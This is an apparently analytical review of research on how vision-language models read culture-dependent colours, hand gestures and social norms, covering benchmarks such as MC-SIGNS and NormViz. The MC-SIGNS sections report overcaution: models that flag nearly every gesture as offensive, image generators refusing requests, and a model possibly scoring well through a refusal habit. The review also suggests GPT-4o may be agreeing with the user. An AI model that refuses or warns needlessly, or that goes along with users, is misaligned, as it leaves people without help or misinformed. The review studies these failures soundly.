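Colouring both options and then swapping the colours helps to test whether models prefer green. Ong (2026) did this in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Ong showed six models an image of the payoff table. In one version, the cell for mutual cooperation was green and the cell for mutual defection was red, and in the other the colours were swapped. In the instructions, the choices were labelled only C and D.

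| Model | Cooperated when cooperation was green (of 1,000) | Cooperated when cooperation was red (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 620 | 36 |
| Pixtral-12B | 970 | 877 |
| GPT-4o | 987 | 918 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 592 | 537 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 418 | 400 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 983 | 979 |

All six models cooperated more often when the cell for cooperation was green, although the differences for Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku could be due to chance. Attention alone doesn't easily explain this result, because both cells were coloured in both versions. If red had attracted the models to a cell, they would have cooperated more often when the cell for cooperation was red.

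The experiment is good evidence that some models favour green options, and the effect was very large for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Ong used only one pair of tables, so the 1,000 rounds show how reliably a model reacted to those two images, not how it would react to other layouts. Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated almost every time with either table, so colour could do little to increase its cooperation.

Colour associations may also affect how models describe people. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, generated pictures of people at work in white, red and blue versions and asked eight models to describe each person objectively. They found colour stereotypes in the descriptions, as well as gender and race stereotypes. Because an image generator made the colour changes, the versions may also have differed in other small details.

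### Is the green-good pattern Western?

Qwen2-VL reacted most strongly in the apparently Western direction, although it comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. A company's location is weak evidence of which pictures and text its models learned from. Basu and colleagues name Qwen-VL, an earlier model in the same family, as an example of a model trained on datasets like the ones they studied, whose English captions often mention the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

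Existing models don't reliably follow the culture of their users' language either. Ananthram and colleagues tested six of them, including two versions of Qwen-VL, on everyday objects, questions about photographs, and emotions in art. Nearly all did better on Western than on East Asian material. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese reduced this gap in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

The pattern may not be especially Western. Red can mean danger or stop in China too, outside the stock market. A model trained only on Chinese material could therefore treat red as a warning in a sentence or a payoff table and still read it as a gain on a stock screen. Neither Ide and colleagues nor Ong gave the models a market example, and both used English. The models Ide and colleagues tested were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and Qwen2-VL dates from 2024. Their results are weak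 evidence of how a current model would read a Shanghai brokerage account.

Two 2026 studies compare languages, but neither tests whether a colour means good or bad. *ArtECulture* (2026) covers the emotions that Chinese, Arabic and English speakers associate with images. Models performed very unevenly across the three cultures, and prompt language did not fully explain the gap. Giving the models cultural information improved their answers most for Chinese, less for Arabic and only slightly for English, which suggests they already knew most of what they needed for English. The images differ in much more than colour, so a model could fail on them without misunderstanding what red means.

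*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied colour more directly, but in text-only models. It compared how the models represent colours in different languages at each layer, or stage of processing. The representations became less alike across languages in the later layers, so a model could represent red similarly in English and Chinese at first and still handle it differently by the time it answers. The study measured how colours relate to one another, so it doesn't show whether the models treat any of them as good or bad.

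To find out whether a model's preference for green is cultural, researchers could repeat Ide and colleagues' test in English and Chinese, including the conditions with positive words in red and negative words in green. They could then add a colour-swap test, which shows the same price data under both colour rules and names the exchange in only some versions. If a model prefers green in ordinary sentences but correctly reads a price screen labelled as Shanghai's, the preference is harmless for reading share prices. If it reads the screen correctly only when the question is in Chinese, an investor in Shanghai who asks in English could get the wrong answer about their account.

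## How models interpret gestures whose meaning changes by country

Researchers have come closer to that kind of test with hand gestures than with colours. They have shown or described a gesture to a model, named a country, and checked whether the model's answer suits that country. Gestures are suited to this test because many have a set meaning that local people can explain.

### Gestures that need no speech

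An emblematic gesture, or emblem, has its own meaning and works without speech, unlike most hand movements in conversation. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition*, a paper on communication disorders, illustrates the difference with baseball. Someone describing a game may trace the path of the ball, point towards home base, or flick a wrist to stress the word "runner". A person who couldn't hear the description would struggle to understand these movements. But when an umpire crosses and extends his arms, everyone who knows the game understands that the runner is safe.

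Emblems often look a little like what they mean. *Emblem Gestures Improve Perception and Evaluation of Non-native Speech* gives an example from Japan, where people signal that food is spicy by holding the bridge of the nose between thumb and index finger. The gesture would probably confuse visitors unless they have felt wasabi in their sinuses.

The psychologists David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang compared emblems across cultures by asking people around the world to produce gestures for a list of spoken messages, then checking whether others from the same region recognised them (Humintell, *Cultural Gestures and Verbal Cues*). Gestures that were similar across cultures tended to carry more basic messages than gestures that varied, according to *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), a summary from Humintell, the company Matsumoto directs. A model could therefore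 interpret gestures for basic messages correctly almost everywhere and still fail on gestures for more specific messages, which differ most between cultures.

### Five gestures that can offend abroad

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) introduced MC-SIGNS, a dataset of gestures with ratings of how offensive they are in different countries. The examples below come from MC-SIGNS and include the number of raters who objected, where the paper gives it.

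| Gesture | In the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed fingers | Good luck | Vietnam: can deeply offend women |
| OK sign | "Sounds good" (1 of 5 objected) | Turkey: homophobic insult (5 of 5) |
| Horns | "Rock on" (0 of 5) | Brazil: a partner's infidelity (at least 4 of 5) |
| Fig sign, with the thumb between two fingers | A game with children (0 of 5) | Indonesia: female genitalia (5 of 5) |
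| Thumbs up | Inoffensive | Iran: offensive |

Public figures have made these mistakes too. Richard Nixon offended people in South America with a double OK sign, and George H. W. Bush did the same in Australia with an inward-facing V sign.

The meaning of the OK sign varies between neighbouring countries and within the United States. Yadav and colleagues describe it as deeply offensive in Brazil, but all five people who rated it for neighbouring Argentina found it inoffensive. The one American rater who objected called it hateful, because white supremacists have used it as a coded symbol. People also pick up gestures from other cultures (*Decoding Psychological States Through Movement*, 2026), so a reversed meaning described in an old travel guide may no longer hold.

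### How MC-SIGNS decides what is offensive

MC-SIGNS covers 25 gestures and 85 countries, but only 288 of the 2,125 possible gesture-country pairs. Yerukola and colleagues took 181 of the 288 from sources that listed places where a gesture is offensive, such as travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies. They added 43 pairs to cover the United States and Canada.

The other 64 pairs came from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were asked to suggest countries where gestures that offend Americans would be acceptable. The suggestions were often wrong, but this did little harm because people rated every pair.

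The researchers recruited 268 raters from 51 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each rated five to seven gestures from their own part of the world, and five people rated each pair of gesture and country. They chose from hateful, offensive, rude, not offensive and unsure.

Raters had to judge whether the gesture could offend others in the country, even if they weren't offended themselves. They were told to consider grandparents, minority groups and past uses that had died out. This is a sensible way to find every possible offence, but the resulting labels are stricter than a traveller would need.

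A pair counts as offensive if at least three raters call it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one calls it hateful. If each of five raters had a 5% chance of choosing "hateful" by mistake, a harmless gesture would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being labeled offensive because at least one of them did so.

Under this rule, MC-SIGNS counts the OK sign as offensive in the United States because of that one "hateful" rating, even though four of the five raters found it inoffensive. A model that called the sign inoffensive there would therefore lose marks, although the sign is one of the best-known examples of a gesture that is acceptable in America. Yerukola and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their analysis with a rule that required all five raters to object, so the main findings don't depend on single votes.

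### Catching offence and raising false alarms

In the first test, vision-language models saw a picture of a gesture and had to label it as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive in a named country. Yerukola and colleagues counted any of the first three labels as flagging the gesture. They measured recall, the share of offensive cases that a model flags, and specificity, the share of inoffensive cases that it does not flag. GPT-4o had a recall of 87% and a specificity of 42%.

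Given 100 offensive cases and 100 inoffensive ones, GPT-4o would flag 87 of the offensive cases and 58 of the inoffensive ones, so 40% of its warnings would be false alarms. If only one case in ten were offensive, which is probably closer to everyday use, about 86% of its warnings would be false alarms.

Balanced accuracy combines the two measures by taking their average:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2 = (87% + 42%) / 2 = 64.5%

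A model that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. GPT-4o does better than that, but much worse than you would expect from its recall alone.

Yerukola and colleagues also tested language models, which read a description of the gesture, and image generators, which were asked to draw it. They counted a refusal to draw the gesture as flagging it.

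| Model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judging pictures | 87% | 42% | 64.5% |
| Imagen 3, drawing | 47.7% | 70% | About 59% |
| DALL-E 3, drawing | 10.7% | 93–99% | 52–55% |
| Gemma 2B, judging descriptions | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Gemma 2B flagged nearly every gesture as offensive, so it caught almost all of the offensive ones. DALL-E 3, by contrast, drew almost anything. Their balanced accuracies are nearly the same, but Gemma 2B would annoy users with needless warnings, while DALL-E 3 would give them offensive pictures.

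The format of the question may explain some of the false alarms. Three of the four labels count as flagging the gesture, so a model that picked labels at random would have a recall of 75% and a specificity of 25%. Chameleon and Llama 3.2 Vision, two other models that flagged too much, came close to this, with recalls of at least 70% and specificities of no more than 42%. The prompt also told models to consider historical and minority perspectives, which may have made cautious models more likely to flag a gesture.

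### Asking how to wish someone luck

The second test described gestures by their purpose, because a traveller is more likely to ask how to wish someone luck in Vietnam than whether crossed fingers are offensive there. Yerukola and colleagues chose ten gestures with harmless or friendly meanings in the United States and asked about countries where those gestures are offensive.

The task depended on the type of model. Image generators had to draw a person wishing someone luck in Vietnam, for example, and language models had to suggest a suitable gesture. Vision-language models saw a picture of crossed fingers, the American gesture, and had to say whether the user could make it to wish someone luck in Vietnam. Drawing, suggesting or approving the American gesture counted as an error. GPT-4o checked the drawings and written suggestions.

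| Model | Task | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Draw a gesture | 84.1% |
| Imagen 3 | Draw a gesture | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Name a gesture | 69.0% |
| GPT-4 | Name a gesture | 36.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Name a gesture | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Judge a picture | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judge a picture | 82.8% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Judge a picture | 12.9% |

GPT-4o flagged 87% of offensive cases when asked about offence, but approved the gesture in 82.8% of cases when asked about a friendly purpose. This gap is probably not mainly due to the two tests using different sets of gestures, since in a further comparison GPT-4o flagged 86.7% of cases in which a gesture that is fine in the United States was offensive in another country.

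GPT-4o often warned about a gesture only when the question asked whether it could offend. A tourist would have been safer asking "Could this offend anyone in Vietnam?" than "Can I use this to wish someone luck in Vietnam?", although the first question would also have produced many false alarms.

A serious weakness of the purpose test, though, is that it covers only places where the gesture offends, so the right answer to every picture is "no". A model that couldn't tell Vietnam from the United States would have an error rate of 0% if it always said "no" and 100% if it always said "yes".

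Phi-3 Vision's 12.9% could therefore reflect good knowledge of gestures or a habit of refusing. GPT-4o's 82.8% could come from applying American meanings or from a habit of agreeing with the user, whose question suggests that the gesture means good luck. The problem is especially clear with Gemma 2B, which had the lowest error rate of any language model on the purpose test but did no better than chance on the first test.

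Researchers could easily add the missing control by asking the same question about the United States, where "yes" is correct. If GPT-4o approved crossed fingers in 98% of American cases and 83% of Vietnamese ones, the country would have some influence on its answer. A rate of 83% in both countries would mean the country had no influence.

An image generator can similarly avoid errors by drawing a wave, or a hand too mangled to recognise. This makes DALL-E 3's 84.1% stronger evidence of a default reading, because the model had to produce the American gesture itself, from a request that didn't mention crossed fingers.

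The sample is also fairly small. The published error rates for vision-language models are all consistent with 116 answers per model, or 58 gesture-country pairs with two wordings each. If the 58 pairs are independent, GPT-4o's error rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

### Naming the country and adding a scene

All the main tests named a country, so the models' mistakes weren't due to missing information about where the gesture took place. Yerukola and colleagues also prompted the image generators to draw each gesture without specifying a country or scene. DALL-E 3 drew all 25. Imagen 3 refused four: the middle finger, the "wanker" gesture, the horns and touching someone's head.

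When the request named a country, Imagen 3 refused 47.7% of the offensive cases and about 30% of the inoffensive ones. Naming a country apparently made it refuse more often overall and distinguish the two kinds of case somewhat better. DALL-E 3's behavior changed much less, and it still drew the gesture in almost nine out of ten offensive cases.

A second version of the prompts described a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam. The added detail should make the task easier. GPT-4 drafted the scenes from the raters' comments, and a researcher checked them. Offensive gestures appeared in situations that raters had warned about, and inoffensive gestures appeared in suitable ones.

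Adding scenes to the requests made the image generators worse at refusing offensive ones. DALL-E 3's refusal rate fell from 10.7% to 4.5%. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that the extra detail reduced the model's focus on the gesture. A gathering of women is a harmless subject, so a filter that looks for harmful words would be less likely to flag the longer request.

The opposite happened with vision-language models. For the models that already flagged too much, recall rose from 70–87% to 80–94%, while specificity fell from 30–42% to 15–33%. They caught more of the offensive gestures, but mainly because they flagged more gestures overall. The scenes made little difference to the language models' results.

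### Is the bias American?

Yerukola and colleagues conclude that all three types of model favour American norms. They tested this on 24 of the gestures, comparing each model's answers for the United States with its answers for countries where raters found the same gesture especially offensive or especially acceptable. They left out the middle finger because their data included no country where it was acceptable.

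The image generators provide the strongest evidence of a bias toward US norms. DALL-E 3 refused to generate 27–41% of the gestures that offend in the United States, but only 8–16% of those that offend elsewhere. Imagen 3 was right 66–67% of the time about gestures that offend only in the United States, compared with 25–33% for those that offend only in the other country in the comparison.

Even so, the names of the gestures may have mattered more than the countries. "Wanker" is a rude word whichever country the request names, while "thumbs up" and "V sign" sound harmless. A filter that reacted only to rude words would seem to follow American norms on this test, even if it contained no information about them. Imagen 3 refused the "wanker" gesture even when the request named no country, which fits this explanation.

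GPT-4o's results don't fit the claim well. For gestures that are inoffensive in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it correctly flagged 86.7% of the foreign cases but also wrongly flagged 70% of the American ones, a difference of only about 17 points. The country seems to have affected GPT-4o's answers, but much less than its general tendency to flag gestures did.

Llama 3.2 Vision did show the expected gap, with 65% accuracy for American contexts and 48.3% for others. But both it and GPT-4o did best in Central America, Northern Europe and Western Africa, which a simple preference for American norms wouldn't explain.

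The purpose test provides better evidence that models default to familiar friendly gestures, especially when they have to draw one. It is less clear whether that default is American. Humintell's *Searching for Universal Gestures* describes crossed fingers as a common Western sign for good luck that came from older Christian traditions. A model could have learned it just as easily from British or Canadian pictures as from American ones.

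### When raters come from another country

MC-SIGNS uses countries as stand-ins for cultures, but many of its raters judged gestures for countries other than their own. Yerukola and colleagues thought recruiting people in all 85 countries would be too difficult, so they matched raters to 18 of the United Nations' geographical subregions. The raters came from 51 countries, so at least 34 of the 85 were not represented among them.

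The subregions can be very broad. The United Nations places Iran in Southern Asia with India, so an Indian could have judged whether a thumbs up offends Iranians. A Brazilian could have rated the OK sign for Argentina. The test depends on differences that a neighbour might miss, even though people often know something about their neighbours' manners.

MC-SIGNS gives each gesture a single label per country, but the handbook chapter *Emblems* (2024) notes that emblems vary between social groups and individuals within a culture. All the raters also wrote in English, so the sample may have favoured people with more exposure to foreign meanings.

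The raters disagreed fairly often. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.39. Yerukola and colleagues expected this because offence is subjective. They also recorded each gesture's meaning and the situations in which it offends. But when local raters disagree this much, a model's "wrong" label may match the minority view. The results are more convincing for gestures such as the OK sign in Turkey, which all five raters labelled the same way.

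### Gesture tests in 2026

The models tested in MC-SIGNS date from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated its tests on 2026 models or scored those models on a similar range of gestures country by country. The error rates of 84.1% and 82.8% are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistake.

In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) tested how well models interpret gestures in different settings, though not in different countries. They combined six gestures with eight settings, such as a construction site and a hospital ward, and asked what a safety system should do. A raised palm might call for an emergency stop in one setting and no action in another.

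GPT-4o, already an old model by then, named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each setting, without looking at the picture, would have scored 58.3%. As with MC-SIGNS, a model that follows a simple answering habit can appear to understand gestures unless researchers calculate what that habit would score.

In *CrossCult-KIBench*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 49 cultural scenarios with questions in English, Chinese and Arabic, and found that the models did worse outside English. Four of the scenarios use photographs of hand gestures, but there is no separate score for them.

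In one example, a model answered a question in Arabic by calling a hand sign friendly and a symbol of peace. According to the reference answer, people often find the sign strange and may misunderstand it. The model seems to have defaulted to a foreign meaning, but this is only one case. The reference answer is also weaker evidence than ratings from people in a particular Arab country, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafted it from people's notes about the scenario.

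Other recent tests cover different hand movements. *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild* (2026) evaluates Gemini 3.5 on gestures that accompany speech, such as spreading the arms to mean "massive". In *CNSL-bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 67.0% on images of Chinese National Sign Language, compared with about 97% for people. GPT-5 might still recognise a thumbs up easily, because a sign language has far more hand shapes to tell apart than MC-SIGNS has gestures.

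## Whether models fail at seeing, knowing or applying a local norm

A model that approves crossed fingers in Vietnam may have misread the hand, may not know the gesture's Vietnamese meaning, or may know it and fail to apply it. The wrong answer is the same in all three cases. In NormViz, Yerukola and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by testing models on both pictures of social behaviour and written descriptions of the same scenes.

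### From a written norm to a pair of pictures

Yerukola and colleagues started with 7,463 written norms for 16 countries from three earlier text benchmarks. GPT-4o scored each norm from 0 to 10 for how easily a picture could show it, and the researchers dropped those that scored below 7. A rule that the bride's family should give a tea set scored too low because a picture can't show which family bought the gift.

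For each remaining norm, GPT-4o described one scene in which the behaviour has a cultural meaning and another in which a small change makes it neutral. One of its instructions was to change a red envelope, like the ones people give at Lunar New Year, to a yellow one, which is supposed to have no particular meaning.

In 27.6% of the final pairs, an image editor made the change to an existing picture, so almost everything else stayed the same. In 65.2%, an image generator drew the two scenes separately. The other 7.2% use real images from the web.

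Three people from the country then judged each pair. They could give each image any of the three labels, regardless of the one GPT-4o had intended, and they checked that both images concerned the same norm. A pair was kept only if a majority agreed on each label and the two labels differed. If the Chinese annotators had found the yellow envelope as meaningful as the red one, that pair would have been excluded.

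### What counts as a good score

The main measure is group accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model labels both images correctly. The model sees one image at a time and labels it "meaningful", "inappropriate" or "benign". If it guesses at random, its expected group accuracy is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11.1%.

A model that always gives the same label scores 0%, because the two labels in a pair always differ. PaliGemma 2 3B scored 0%, and its results for each label match those of a model that labels every image as meaningful. If the test had scored each image separately, always giving that label would have scored 39%.

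A model can also beat the 1/9 (11.1%) baseline without looking at the pictures. In 63.7% of the pairs, one image is meaningful and the other benign. A model that picks randomly between those two labels for each image gets a quarter of these pairs right, for a group accuracy of 15.9%. Many of the 21 models failed to beat that score.

| Model | Group accuracy | F1, meaningful | F1, inappropriate | F1, benign |
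|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 66.8 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 60.3 | 13.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 58.8 | 17.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 61.8 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 0.0% | 56.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

F1 runs from 0 to 100, and is high only if a model finds most of the images with a label and rarely gives that label to others. GPT-5.2 scored 17.9 on the "inappropriate" label, lower than the roughly 31 it would have scored by calling every image inappropriate.

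The F1 scores also put an upper limit on the share of inappropriate images each model caught. GPT-5.2 caught at most 18% and GPT-4o at most 23%, assuming their warnings were at least as accurate as random ones. Yet GPT-4o flagged 87% of offensive gestures in MC-SIGNS. The choice of labels may explain much of the difference, since three of the four labels in MC-SIGNS counted as a warning, compared with one of three here.

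### Which countries were hardest

Yerukola and colleagues compared each model's score for a country with that model's overall score. For Kenya and India, 17 of the 21 models did worse than their overall score, as did 16 for Indonesia. For Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France, only three to six did.

The results only partly fit their description of the Global South as harder for models. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the easier countries, while 15 models did worse than usual on the United States, the same number as on China. The American result rests on only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam, and the kinds of behaviour shown may also differ between countries. Still, if the models knew American norms and applied them everywhere, these results would be hard to explain.

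### Replacing the pictures with words

To find out how much of the problem was visual, Yerukola and colleagues ran the test two more ways. They first added a description to each picture, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", and then gave the model only the description. They had used the same descriptions to generate or search for the images.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
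|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

GPT-5.2 got twice as many pairs right from text descriptions as from pictures. The descriptions don't state the norms, so it must already have known many norms that it failed to apply to the pictures. With the descriptions, its F1 for inappropriate behaviour rose from 17.9 to 56.5, a much larger gain than for the other two labels.

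But GPT-5.2 still got 54.7% of the pairs wrong without any images, so better vision would not be enough. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the harder barrier, but they caution that the two extra conditions don't separate the causes cleanly.

I think the evidence for both problems is good, but the evidence for ranking them is weak.

One difficulty is that a description tells a model which detail matters, as well as making up for errors in what it sees. A picture of a dinner also shows clothes, faces, dishes and furniture, while the description focuses on the chopsticks. A model could recognise every object in the picture and still not notice which one matters. GPT-4o may be an example. When the test was being built, it graded the pictures as good matches for their descriptions, so it could apparently find the relevant detail when told what to look for, although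 it may also have approved some pictures too readily.

The ranking also depends on how well a person would do, and Yerukola and colleagues give no human score. Suppose a local person agrees with the majority label on 85% of images, with independent errors. That person would get 72% of pairs right (0.85²). GPT-5.2 would be 27 points behind on descriptions, only slightly more than the 23 points it gained when words replaced pictures. If the person agreed on 80% of images, they would get 64% of pairs right and the remaining gap would be 19 points, making the visual problem the larger one. A human score this low is possible, since annotators could qualify for the study by getting four out of five deliberately clear pairs right.

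Even the remaining gap would combine two causes. A model that fails on the chopsticks may not know that the arrangement is disrespectful, or may know this but not apply it to the picture. Giving models the written norm with each picture would help separate the two causes, but neither extra condition included it.

### Limits of the labels and pictures

Yerukola and colleagues report that 38.6% of annotations passed their checks, almost exactly the share of candidate pairs that survived. Strict filtering should make the remaining labels better, but the low survival rate shows how often the generated pictures, the intended labels and local opinion did not match. Even a label with majority support can have been rejected by one of the three annotators.

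The line between "meaningful" and "benign" is particularly hard to draw. An envelope's yellow colour may have no special meaning, but someone who sees the envelope given at a family gathering could reasonably call the gift meaningful. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs depend on this distinction. Confusing the two labels lowers a model's score as much as missing an insult does, even though the insult would matter far more to a traveller.

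Most of the images are also artificial, and models scored lower on the real ones. Gemini 3 Flash's average F1 across the three labels was 58.4 on separately generated images and 37.0 on real ones. Only about 240 pairs use real images, so this comparison is less precise than the overall scores, but it suggests that those scores may overstate the models' ability.

### Evidence from objects, videos and memes

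Tests of cultural objects give a cleaner comparison between words and pictures. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions about 1,090 things such as foods and musical instruments. For example, they might ask in which region people play the nadaswaram, a wind instrument, at weddings. In another version, they showed a picture of the instrument and replaced its name with "this wind instrument".

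GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% when given a thing's name and 40.2% when given its picture, so it had learned many facts that it couldn't retrieve from an image. Larger models didn't close the gap. The largest version of Qwen3-VL tested was 21 points better than the smallest at describing a thing from its name, but less than two points better at naming it from a picture.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models reason about norms better from text than from images, though it covered only five norms. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) found that models watching long videos made many more mistakes in perceiving cultural content than in reasoning. This looks like the opposite of the NormViz conclusion, but the tasks differ, and a video gives a model many more chances to miss something.

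Early mistakes can also hide later ones. MINERVA-Cultural found another 78 reasoning errors after looking past the perception errors. If a model doesn't see the chopsticks, its answer can't show whether it knows the norm. Counting only the first error therefore makes perception look like a larger share of the problem than it is.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) offers a better way to sort errors on factual questions. It checks whether the model recognises the thing in the picture, then whether it can answer the question, and if not, whether naming the thing helps it answer. A similar test for norms could check whether a model noticed the upright chopsticks before asking it what they mean.

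The newest models in NormViz date from around the end of 2025, and no scores on it appear to be available for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,253 Chinese and English memes, many of them about anime, comics and games. In one, an ancient Chinese official holds an Oscar statuette. A model described the image correctly but didn't recognise the official as Zhuge Liang mourning Zhou Yu, and it mistook a joke about performed grief for one about political scheming.

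Wang and colleagues had models explain each meme in their own words, then scored whether the explanation covered the required visual details and background knowledge.

| Model | All visual details covered | All background knowledge covered | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 69.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 55.1% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7% | 50.9% | 38.3% |

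All 26 models covered visual details more reliably than background knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write and grade the checklists, so its lead over the others is less certain than this pattern.

In the median model, only 2.2% of explanations identified the characters and gave the background but still missed the point, while 13.0% identified the characters but lacked the background. The 2.2% figure may understate how often newer models have trouble applying what they know, because a model that gives the right background has already picked it out from everything else it knows, which may be the hard part of applying a norm.

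### When the label is right but the reason is poor

A model can label a scene correctly without understanding it by taking a symbolic shortcut, such as assuming that fire means a festival. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* looked for such shortcuts with 77 pictures of fires: 30 from Western festivals, 37 from non-Western traditions and 10 from emergencies.

The models clearly did better on well-known events. GPT-4o named every Burning Man picture correctly, but all nine models scored 0% on Huobajie, the torch festival of China's Yi people. Some models also mistook emergencies for celebrations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised seven of the ten emergencies but described one wildfire as a Guy Fawkes Night bonfire with a public gathering.

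These are wrong labels, however, and the study offers little evidence of correct labels with wrong explanations. Its prompt asked for the name and category of the "cultural event or tradition", which encouraged models to answer with a festival, and it didn't ask for reasons. The published explanations are a few examples. In one, GPT-4o correctly identifies Huobajie from the participants' Yi clothing, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 0% on that festival.

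Multiple-choice tests can reward a different shortcut, which is to prefer positive descriptions whatever the picture shows. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, asked models what people in cultural scenes think, feel and intend, and the best accuracy was 93.88%. They warn that the models may have taken this shortcut, which would work wherever the correct answer is usually the positive one. In NormViz, a model that always chose the positive label would get every pair wrong.

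### Whether more training repairs the failure

Yerukola and colleagues also built a training set of about 64,000 synthetic images for the same 16 countries. They took the norms from a separate collection and removed any that matched the test. Each image came with an explanation of what it showed and how this related to the local norm.

Training on this set raised Qwen3-VL-4B's group accuracy from 14.9% to 27.7% and the 8B version's from 19.6% to 26.7%, putting both ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. But both Qwen models still failed on more than 70% of pairs, and the 4B model's score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

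Part of the improvement probably came from learning to use the labels. The 4B model's F1 for benign images rose from 41.3 to 62.6, while its F1 for meaningful ones barely changed, from 59.7 to 60.5. The best training mix also contained more examples of meaningful behaviour than of inappropriate behaviour, as the test does. On real images, the 8B model's average F1 improved by only 3.3 points.

In another experiment, Yerukola and colleagues trained the models on the norms in the test, using new pictures. The 4B model's group accuracy was 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after training on other norms, and the 8B model's was 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, the gains should have been much larger.

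They conclude that a lack of information about the norms was not the bottleneck in this training setup. This doesn't fit well with their explanation of the main results, that models lack the cultural knowledge to judge the behaviour. Perhaps the models already had information about many of the norms but couldn't connect it with pictures. The training may also have been too light for the models to learn new facts, in which case the experiment gives little evidence of what they lacked.

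Training works better when the task is to recognise things. Liu and colleagues found that training on cultural images from some continents also improved results on images from others. In *CultureCLIP*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained the CLIP encoder on synthetic pictures of similar-looking cultural objects, which improved its ability to tell them apart by up to 5.49% on some tasks.

But teaching a model to name an object doesn't necessarily connect that name with the model's other knowledge of the object. Nikandrou and colleagues used several methods to correct individual recognition errors for the nadaswaram and other objects, and each succeeded at least 83.8% of the time. The corrected models still answered no more than about 28% of related questions correctly. Most of their answers to these questions didn't change, and performance fell sharply once the researchers had made 50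 corrections to the same model.

### Whether supplying the information helps

A user can also put the missing information in the question. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,060 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows a particular object, such as a thavil (a kind of drum). Many of the wrong options were deliberately similar objects. The models answered with no help, with a Wikipedia summary, with an example picture, or with both.

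People who didn't know the objects used the help well, with an F1 of 73.1 when given the summary, 74.5 with the example picture and 80.9 with both. Only two of the seven open models that could accept both improved on their unaided results. Adding the summary made all the models answer "yes" more often. They may have taken a description of a thavil, for example, to fit other drums too.

The summaries did help most models when the choice was easy, such as telling a drink from an animal. The models could therefore use the text, but not well enough to distinguish similar objects. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 11 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 88.9 without the extra material, and the researchers didn't test whether adding it would improve its answers.

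Newer models benefit more from supplied information, though supplying it has a drawback. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up the characters a meme may refer to, searches the web and gives the results to the model along with the picture. With this system, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of complete explanations rose from 60.3% to 63.9%.

That small net gain is the difference between two larger changes. For every 1,000 memes, the system repaired about 105 of the 397 explanations that had failed and spoiled about 69 of the 603 that had been complete. In all four models that Wang and colleagues studied in detail, searching improved coverage of background knowledge but reduced coverage of visual details. They suspect that the retrieved text causes the model to take less from the picture.

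The rule for reading a price screen fits in one sentence, so it should be easier to use than an encyclopedia summary or a page of search results. Neither study tested a rule that short.

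## Financial chart benchmarks and the colour rule each assumes

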